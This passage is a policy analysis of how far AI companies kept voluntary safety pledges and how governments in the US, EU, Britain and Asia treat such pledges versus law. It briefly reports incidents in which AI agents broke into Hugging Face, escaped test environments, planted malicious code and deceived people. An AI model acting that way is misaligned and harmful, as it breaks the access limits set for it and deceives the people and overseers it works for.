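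The companies' average score was 53% and the median was 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed about a year after the others. Cohere and Stability AI, the two signatories from outside the United States, scored 43% and 37%.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
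| Marking or tracing AI-made content | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 (Google) |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% | 2 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 |

The last row has two sets of figures because the paper gives Palantir no marks for this commitment in the text but full marks in the table of scores. The 92% in the first row is also slightly inflated, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and most of those got full marks by default. Among the eight that did make such models, the average was 84%.

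All 16 companies publicly reported what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, lost points for not reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses.

The scores for research on societal risks are harder to interpret. Anthropic and Apple both scored 50%, although they were at opposite ends of the overall ranking. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company did, because the pledge gave them no basis for a stricter test. They came to question whether such broad commitments mean anything.

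The study's main limit is that a company that did the work but published nothing about it scored zero. The average therefore means that the researchers found no published proof for 47% of the promises, not that companies broke them. Google, for instance, got no point for sharing information with governments, although Nolan and Kahn (2025) note in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had given earlier Gemini models to the British government's AI institute for evaluation. The two companies that got the point, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreements with the American institute. Some scores may also be too high, since they rest on the companies' own accounts.

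This limit hardly affects the score for public reporting, the one commitment that required companies to publish. That score, 64%, is probably the closest in the study to a true compliance rate. The 55% for societal research could be much too high or much too low.

Governments elsewhere have had little other evidence to judge by. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cited only one study for the finding that companies had kept earlier promises inconsistently, doing best at marking AI-generated content and worst at protecting model weights.

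### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Despite its third place, Google faced the most prominent foreign accusation of a broken pledge. On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter, and TIME reported it first. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the letter called Google's delay a "failure to honour" its commitment.

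These press reports and the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* agree on most of the facts.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", with no safety report. Within days all free users can use it. |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says that there is no model card because the release is experimental. |
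| 9 April | Fortune reports that Google has not answered questions about whether the British or American institute tested the model. |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, 22 days after the release, with a brief section on safety tests. |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with specific test results. It mentions outside testers but does not name them. |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report. |
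| 29 August | TIME publishes Google's statement that the British institute received the model, but only after the release. |

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models go through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The institute did get the model, but by Google's own account had not tested it before the public release. A reader would naturally take Google's statement to mean that the testing came first.

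The letter's complaint that Google reported late has little support in the wording of the pledges. Neither the Seoul text nor the White House pledge, which Nolan and Kahn think almost certainly covered this model, set a deadline for public reporting, and Google did report. The complaint is stronger when judged by the purpose of the reports, because hundreds of millions of people could use the model for weeks before Google published its test results. Those results showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas that included hacking.

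Google's defence that the release was experimental is unconvincing. The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", so Google could claim that an experimental release was not yet a deployment. A company could then delay its safety report for as long as it called the model experimental. The parliamentarians asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, which would have closed this loophole.

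Bishop Steven Croft of Oxford, who signed the letter, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute both compared the release to selling a car before checking that it was safe. The comparison is slightly unfair, since Google said it had tested the model before release. A closer one would be a carmaker that runs crash tests before the car goes on sale but publishes the results a month after.

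The accusation about outside testers is the strongest, and it seems right, at least for the months before August. In paragraph VIII the companies promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing their models' risks. A company that involved nobody could keep this promise by saying so. Google declined to answer direct questions in April, published a model card that named nobody, and gave its answer to a magazine five months after the release. It could argue that the paragraph calls for a general explanation, not one for every model. But Google was hardly explaining how governments are involved when it wouldn't tell reporters whether one had tested its newest model.

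The parliamentarians also had reason to be unhappy that the British institute got the model late, but Google did not break the Seoul text by giving it late. Under the text's first paragraph, companies consider evaluations by independent testers, their home governments, and other bodies that those governments think appropriate. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google signed the pledge, and its home government is the American one. The Bletchley Park undertaking on testing before release would have been a better basis for the complaint.

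Google's defenders could fairly add that other companies disclosed less, though that doesn't show that Google kept its word. When the letter came out, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. OpenAI had taken the same 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, and it published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI in the UK, told TIME that the group had picked Google because it was nearby. Foreign critics, then, don't necessarily start with the worst offender, and a company that is accused while its less open rivals are left alone may conclude that it gains nothing by being open.

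The British government avoided giving a verdict. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked for its assessment of whether Google had kept its commitments in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the reply of the minister Feryal Clark, who said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and welcomed a safety framework Google had recently published. Her reply to another question that day, about how the government would get signatories to honour their commitments, began with the same sentence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

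By the end of the year the government had signed a non-binding partnership with Google DeepMind, which a minister described that December in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). A government that wants early access to a company's models and priority access to its tools for British scientists has good reasons not to accuse the company of breaking promises.

Google may have changed its practice anyway. According to a parliamentary question from January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British institute had received Gemini 3 before its release. The questioner asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same access. The letter may have helped, but Google had also given the institute earlier Gemini models before anybody complained, so this could be a return to its old practice. The minister refused to give a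 "running commentary" on which models the institute was testing, citing commercial and security sensitivities, so members of parliament cannot find out from their own government which companies are cooperating, even though Britain has the best access to these models of any country.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister in September 2026. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asks how confident the government is that developers test their models robustly enough before release.

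### Which companies published a safety framework

The promise to publish a safety framework leaves less room for argument. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks which companies have published one. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published that month, lists frameworks from twelve of the twenty. METR's separate list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, identifies the other eight. Six have published no framework, IBM has only summarised how it already governs AI, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having failed to honour the commitment.

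Among the twenty signatories, companies headquartered outside the United States also appear to have broken their AI promises.

| Headquarters | Signatories | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection |
| Elsewhere | 9 | 3 (Cohere, G42, Naver) | 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The American companies did much better than the others at keeping the one Seoul promise with a clear deadline, which was to publish a framework. None of the three Chinese signatories published one, and neither did the French company Mistral, although France hosted the summit that served as the deadline. Some of the eight signatories that didn't publish a framework might say that they don't build frontier models, the only models the pledge covers, but that would leave it unclear why they signed.

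A company's framework can also fall short of what the company promised. The Seoul promise to stop at the threshold requires a framework with conditions for stopping. METR compared the twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Cohere's has neither, so it is hard to see how it meets this part of the pledge.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI (2025), is much more detailed. It scores the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A framework that matched the best score any company got on each criterion would have reached 54%, so the low scores can't be entirely due to the science being young.

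No company promised in Seoul to meet the standards of a nuclear plant, so a low score here does not mean a company broke its promise. But one finding does bear on the Seoul pledge, which says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what they meant. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such vagueness makes it difficult to determine whether companies have kept their commitments.

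The study covers only what the companies wrote down, and their practice may be better or worse. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 38% on governance against 12% for Google DeepMind, partly because G42 promised annual outside audits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a company further from the frontier may find such promises easier to publish because it faces less pressure to carry them out. Very few outsiders have checked any company's practice against its framework, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that standardised external audits do not yet exist.

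### When a company rewrites its own promise

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that an outside review had found the leading companies quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols.

Stelling and colleagues found that two companies weakened their commitments while they were being scored. One was xAI, whose February 2025 framework committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. The August version says only that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement.

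Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. One threshold in version 2.0 was an AI that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 dropped the number. It also replaced the names of three internal councils that would oversee decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". And it allows Google DeepMind to justify releasing a model by how little risk it would add to what competitors had already released.

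That last change makes the framework even harder to judge from outside, because a critic now also has to know how risky competitors' models are. It could also lower standards across the industry, since each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the others a reason to relax theirs. But the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals use weaker safeguards.

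Anthropic's revision got the most attention abroad. In February 2026, the company dropped the promise to pause from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research centre that began in Oxford, explains that the pause was tied to set capability levels, each with its own required protections. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, quote the company's description of what replaced "hard commitments": "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for published risk reports and outside reviewers.

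In London, City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one, and called the change "the beginning of a scary slippery slope". In India, Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic* opened by saying that the guardrails were off, but it also gave the company's reasons at some length. Anthropic cited its rivals' pace and a turn among policymakers towards competitiveness and growth. Neither article quoted anyone from its own country's government.

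Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what one thinks the promise was. The company withdrew its promise to pause, and neither newspaper reports that it had already reached the point at which it was supposed to pause and carried on. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely still think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer give any weight to such commitments. They have a point, because a promise to stop is only useful if it still holds when stopping would hurt the company. But the old promise was weaker than the headlines suggested. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic had already said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

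Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model with unacceptable risks, with no exception for what competitors do. The new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the commitments also let signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues found no such justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Under the text of the commitments, those two changes are therefore the clearer lapses, even though Anthropic gave up the more important promise.

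## Whether a promise can stand in for a law

When xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their safety frameworks in 2025, nobody had the power to stop them. Some governments accept this in exchange for rules that companies can update quickly, while others think it shows why a country needs a law.

### Substitute, stage or supplement

A government that treats a pledge as a substitute for law doesn't plan to legislate as long as companies broadly keep their word. The main argument for this is that companies know their models better than officials do and can act faster. A company that discovers a new danger can start testing for it the same week, while a legislature may take years to agree on a text that is out of date when it passes. The main weakness is that the pledge doesn't cover companies that never signed it, and they may be the most careless ones. A foreign government has another reason for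 doubt, because it probably can't summon the chief executives when something goes wrong.

A pledge can also be a step towards law. Companies try out a practice, regulators see which parts work, and the legislature makes those parts compulsory. This has partly happened with safety frameworks, which companies promised in Seoul to publish and which California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish since January 2026. But a pledge doesn't guarantee a law, and no federal law followed the 2023 White House commitments.

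Other governments use a pledge to supplement a law. The law sets a duty, and the pledge spells out how to meet it or adds something the law leaves out. This is the safest of these positions for the public, since a company that breaks its promise still has the legal duty. But it requires both a law and the ability to enforce it against a company on another continent, and most governments don't have both.

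People who sign the same text can view it differently. Duball reports that after the companies signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told reporters it was only a start. Duball also notes that President Trump still opposes federal legislation. The text would suit either of them, since it allows for a later law but commits the companies to the four layers of control "regardless of whether this is required", as quoted in The Tribune.

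### The American position

Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding", but ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called it a statement of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations". Duball reports that Johnson also said technical progress had made the legislative ideas of a House task force on AI obsolete, and that consensus was elusive. His point about technical progress is a fair one against detailed technical rules, but weaker against a law that would only require companies to have an outside auditor, which they had just promised to do.

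Trump's own reason was that it is "very hard" for somebody to get into these models because they are so complex. But the third layer of the Joint Commitment calls for independent outsiders to assess whether a company's controls work. If outsiders can do that for a company, they could presumably do it for a government too.

The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, argues the case more carefully. It likes that each company chooses its own auditor and that the auditor needs no government licence. An audit might find a faulty process before anyone gets hurt. If something went wrong, the audit record would help a court decide whether the company had been reckless or had run into a danger nobody knew about. But an auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same problem, but the law sets standards for them and can punish them.

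The Cato Institute also sees gaps in the agreement. A new developer that had never signed could ignore it unless the courts came to treat it as the industry's standard of care, which would take time. Smaller companies had no say in rules that may one day apply to them. The document doesn't specify which agency would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution, or whether the punishment would be a fine or something like an export ban. The Cato Institute worries that this vagueness lets the executive branch do whatever it likes, whereas critics abroad mostly worry that Washington will do too little with the agreement.

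The deadlines that the White House and the six companies agreed on 3 December 2026 settle some of this. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) quotes the White House's wording. The last column below is an assessment of how much people outside the company would learn from each.

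| Deadline | What each company promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company or the auditor confirms it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
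| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Very little, since a company that aimed and missed has kept its word |

Stan points out that the promise sets no deadline for the audit itself. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on New Year's Eve and not receive a report for a year. The companies also write their own minimum standards. Still, by February anyone will be able to ask six named companies who their auditor is.

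### Enforcing a promise through consumer law

A voluntary pledge may have legal force because consumer law forbids companies to mislead their customers. In the United States, a claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used this rule against companies that broke promises they had made voluntarily in their privacy policies. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that tells the public an independent auditor checks its models when it has no auditor.

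On 30 September, the day after the signing, a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. The agency can demand documents, and ABC News notes that its investigations can end in civil penalties. The investigation almost certainly isn't about the Joint Commitment, which was only a day old, but it shows that the FTC is willing to investigate these companies. It is less clear whether the White House would be willing to do so. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

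Consumer authorities elsewhere could try something similar. Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company can be found to have misled consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and the breach must be one that would affect what an average consumer buys. The promise to hire an auditor by 31 December would probably pass the first test. The promise to "aim" for a board meeting would fail it, and so would most of the Seoul text, with its repeated "as appropriate".

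The second test is harder to meet. An authority would need to show that people chose a chatbot partly because its maker had promised an audit, and most users have probably never heard of the Joint Commitment. A business buying AI for a hospital might well have chosen on those grounds, but the directive protects only consumers. Consumer law is therefore a plausible remedy when a company breaks a specific promise that it has advertised widely. It can't make a vague promise specific, and a company can avoid the legal risk by promising less.

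### What European governments asked for instead

European press coverage of the accord began by contrasting it with the EU's approach. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) noted that the pledge was not legally binding, whereas in Europe the same companies could face fines of up to 3% of their global turnover.

On the day of the signing, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, spoke at a conference in Brussels. According to the Armenian news site mitk.am, her speech was about Washington's opposition to international rules, not the accord. She said that despite this opposition the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI safety and security, and would apply its own rules in the meantime. The Americans feared that regulation would hold back innovation, but she thought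 well-designed rules help it because people are more willing to use a technology they trust. She also referred to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, planted malicious code and deceived people.

Two weeks earlier, after several chief executives had called for a slowdown in AI, Virkkunen said that an agreement to slow down was unrealistic because somebody is always willing to speed up. ABC Color's *Vicepresidenta de la CE no ve realista un acuerdo global* (2026) reports that she wanted countries to concentrate on common safety rules, particularly for cybersecurity. Countries could break safety rules too, but they would have less reason to. A country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, while a country that keeps its models away from terrorists loses little and is safer even if others don't do the same.

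She also seems to think that the United States will end up with binding rules whatever its president prefers. In early September she argued that the country was reaching the same protections as Europe through its courts and state laws, according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026). On that view, the Joint Commitment is a step towards law, though Trump doesn't intend it as one. The lawsuits against OpenAI and the Californian statute partly support her, but a state law can't do much to protect a user in Spain.

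### The Finnish and Norwegian initiative

Eight days before the companies signed in Washington, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations General Assembly. The appeal has 22 signatures, from the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Besides Finland and Norway, the countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

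The appeal makes a request of each of three groups:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
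3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The word "mandatory" is odd here because the signatories ask companies to develop protocols that include mandatory testing, but don't ask governments to require it. A company could read this as an invitation to make testing compulsory for its own staff, which would still be a voluntary commitment. The signatories may have chosen the wording so that governments could sign whether or not they had AI laws.

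Even so, the appeal asks for more than the companies promised a week later. It calls for models to be tested before release and for evaluators to assess their risks, whereas the auditors under the Joint Commitment check whether a company's own controls work as intended. It also calls for governments to share incident reports, which the Joint Commitment doesn't mention. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for something close to this at the UN Security Council on 23 September. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) quotes him as proposing common standards for testing models, a system for notifying states of serious incidents, and a way for states to verify that others were keeping their commitments. The Joint Commitment, which he signed six days later, includes none of these proposals.

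Stubb would prefer to model the institution on the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the UN. He wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved, and Støre hopes the G7 and G20 groups of large economies will take it up, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The agency's inspectors can enter a country's nuclear sites because that country has agreed to let them. An AI inspectorate would need the same consent from the countries where the leading developers work, but neither the United States nor China signed the appeal.

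The statement is itself a voluntary commitment, made by governments. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The article also lists Britain and France among the countries that did not sign. India, Italy, Japan, Poland and South Korea did not sign at the launch either.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the appeal from the other direction. Quoted in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that negotiating a treaty would take years, during which the companies could carry on. He wanted the EU to enforce the law it already had, and both the EU and the United States to apply their laws against computer intrusion,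 with prison for executives or fines in the billions. He has a good case where an AI agent has broken into someone's computer, but those laws apply once the damage is done. A treaty, if states ever agreed on one, could require tests beforehand, and governments could pursue it while enforcing existing laws.

### London and Paris collect signatures

Britain did not join the Nordic appeal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, ChannelNews reports. On 30 November 2026 he called for global cooperation on AI, warning of a "tipping point" beyond which AI could put data at greater risk and escape human control. LaCasse dates this call to a few days before the Dumfries House Principles, ten general statements that AI companies helped to write at King Charles's invitation. Burnham also attended the Buckingham Palace reception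 for their publication.

The early reactions to the principles came mainly from the press and from the people involved. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* presented them as an agreement meant to build trust in AI, and quoted James Arroyo, director of the charity that published them, calling them "the beginning not the end". No government offered the principles as a replacement for legislation. They are best seen as a very early step toward law, since even the people who wrote them present them as a guide to later choices. But it would be hard to say what a law based on "AI must serve human beings and the environment" would require a company to do.

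France gathered signatures of its own. At the Security Council in September, its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for stronger safeguards without delay and wanted states to set the rules through the UN and together with the companies. This led in November to the Paris Call, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration. Its signatories reaffirm their "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French AI safety group CeSIA that the call lacked teeth.

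Five of the nine governments that signed in Paris (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also signed the Nordic appeal. They evidently don't think collecting promises from companies gets in the way of seeking an international institution. France, Finland and the Netherlands already had a law to fall back on.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is harder to classify than any of these texts, because signing it is voluntary but the EU's AI Act makes the underlying duties mandatory. The Act requires every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious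 incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code to supply that detail after consulting more than a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign the code has to convince the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

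| Chapter | Which models | What signatories undertake |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All general-purpose models | To fill in a standard form on the model's design, training and uses, keep it current, and share the relevant parts with business customers and, on request, with regulators |
| Copyright | All general-purpose models | To collect only data they may lawfully access, respect machine-readable requests not to use a website's content, and handle complaints from copyright holders |
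| Safety and security | Only models with systemic risk | To write a safety framework, assess risks before release, send the results to the Commission's AI Office, use outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents |

The third chapter contains much of what companies had promised in Seoul, but in more specific terms. For example, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. It may skip outside evaluation only on stated grounds, such as being unable to find a qualified evaluator.

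By the time the duties took effect in August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that the copyright provisions went too far and that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

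Meta's objection matters because, if the code did demand more than the law, companies would take on extra duties by signing. The code is more specific than the Act, and a company could reasonably think that some of the code's measures go beyond what the Act requires. But Meta was free to refuse for that reason, and the Act still applied to it when it did. Meta had already signed the White House and Seoul pledges, and it later signed the Joint Commitment. A regulator might conclude that Meta objects more to having its promises checked than to making them.

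Mistral did the reverse. By the end of 2025 it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but it had signed a code that requires a framework for any model above the threshold. This doesn't show that Mistral became more sincere. The Act would require it to manage the risks of such models anyway, and signing may save it trouble, since the Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and may ask non-signatories for more information. In terms of costly signals, the law has reduced the extra burden of signing for every company, so a signature reveals little about what a company cares about. This hardly matters to a government, which no longer has to guess whether a company is sincere because it can punish one that breaks the law.

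The Commission gained that power only on 2 August 2026, although companies have had the duties since August 2025. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, examine a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some reports give 7%, but that is the maximum for practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. When the Commission sets a fine, it also takes into account the promises a company made in the code.

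The Commission has sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, so some of them must not have been among the 27 that had signed all or part of the code by August 2025. A request doesn't mean that the Commission suspects a breach, but a company can be fined just for giving a false or misleading answer. Google took five months to say publicly whether a government institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. British parliamentarians could only write an open letter about it, whereas the Commission could have set Google a deadline.

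The code is the best argument for treating a promise as a supplement to law, but it has limits. Signatories give most of the information to the AI Office, and they have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and reports only when this is necessary to deal with a risk. The European public may therefore learn less than officials do, and people in other countries have no right to be told anything. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the market, and it is debatable how far it covers models that developers keep for their own use. Many of the incidents of 2026 involved such models.

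Laws can also weaken over time. In November 2025 the Commission itself proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, has said that Washington will not allow American companies to be regulated so heavily that it holds them back against China, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. A government can abandon a law under pressure, just as a company can abandon a promise, but the government has to do so in public and usually with a vote.

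### Japan, India and Singapore

Some governments that take the dangers seriously still prefer not to legislate in the European way. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a British government announcement from May 2024, lists India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea among the 27 countries that, along with the EU, signed a ministerial statement in Seoul. All the signatories accepted that frontier AI could pose severe risks, for example by helping people make chemical or biological weapons, but they differ over what to do about it.

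Japan's AI law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, has no penalties. It asks companies to cooperate with government measures, and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give guidance and advice. The government says it wants to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It worries that Japanese companies and people have been slow to adopt the technology and that many are uneasy about it. In early 2025, an expert group advised the government to rely on companies' own efforts and to use binding rules only where those would not be enough. Criminal law, copyright law and the rules for particular industries still apply.

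Japan has also tried to make voluntary promises easier to compare. When it chaired the G7 in 2023, it led the work on an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, later produced a questionnaire for companies to report how they follow the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese telecommunications company NTT have published answers. Every company answers the same questions, which fixes one fault of earlier pledges, but nobody checks the answers, so readers still have to trust the companies to report accurately.

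The Indian government's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, list "innovation over restraint" as one of seven principles. They argue that existing laws, such as those on data protection and information technology, can deal with many of the risks, and they recommend voluntary measures, a database of AI incidents, and further law only where a gap appears. At the AI summit it hosted in February 2026, India also obtained promises from leading developers to share aggregated data on how people use their systems and to test models in more languages. Earlier pledges had not covered languages, so a government that prefers soft rules gained something useful by negotiating.

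India does impose some binding rules on AI. In the same month, it changed its internet rules to require labels on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and to make platforms remove unlawful content much faster. India legislates on harms that people are already suffering and relies on guidance for those that may come later. This is sensible for deepfakes, which a regulator can find and remove. It may work less well for a model that helps someone make a weapon, because legislating after people have been harmed is too late to protect them.

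Singapore has gone furthest in building practical tools instead of passing general legislation. Its government publishes model governance frameworks that companies may adopt, and added one for AI agents in January 2026. It also developed AI Verify, a free testing toolkit that lets a company check its system against a set of principles and show others the results. Officials said in 2023 that they wanted to learn how companies used the technology before deciding whether to regulate it. Singapore has still legislated where it saw a definite harm, and in 2024 it banned deepfakes of candidates during elections.

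Singapore did sign the Nordic appeal. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong gave as his reason that the risks cross borders and "effective safeguards will require international cooperation" (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). His position is consistent, because a country of six million people can't expect OpenAI to redesign a model to comply with its law, and a strict law might only persuade companies to launch elsewhere first. An international standard would protect Singapore without that disadvantage. For the same reason, many small countries with no AI law might welcome a binding rule if somebody else enforced it.

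The case for soft rules is therefore strongest for a country with little leverage, for practices that are still changing, and for harms that existing law already covers. It doesn't justify relying on a pledge to guard against a catastrophic risk. Japan, India and Singapore could all legislate in response to a scandal, but only after the event. Until then, they depend partly on precautions that companies take because of EU or Californian rules.

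### South Korea, from host to legislator

In May 2024, South Korea hosted the summit that produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Its National Assembly passed a general law on AI, usually called the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026.

South Korea's law both supports and regulates the AI industry. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label what it produces. They have extra duties for "high-impact" uses in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and monitor safety incidents. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in the country so that the authorities have a local contact.

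The pledge probably didn't cause the law. Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years before the summit, and the final text merged 19 of them. The law's safety duties for large models do resemble what the companies promised in Seoul, and the pledge may have given those provisions some momentum. It plainly didn't prevent the law, which counts against the fear that a government that collects promises will lose interest in legislating.

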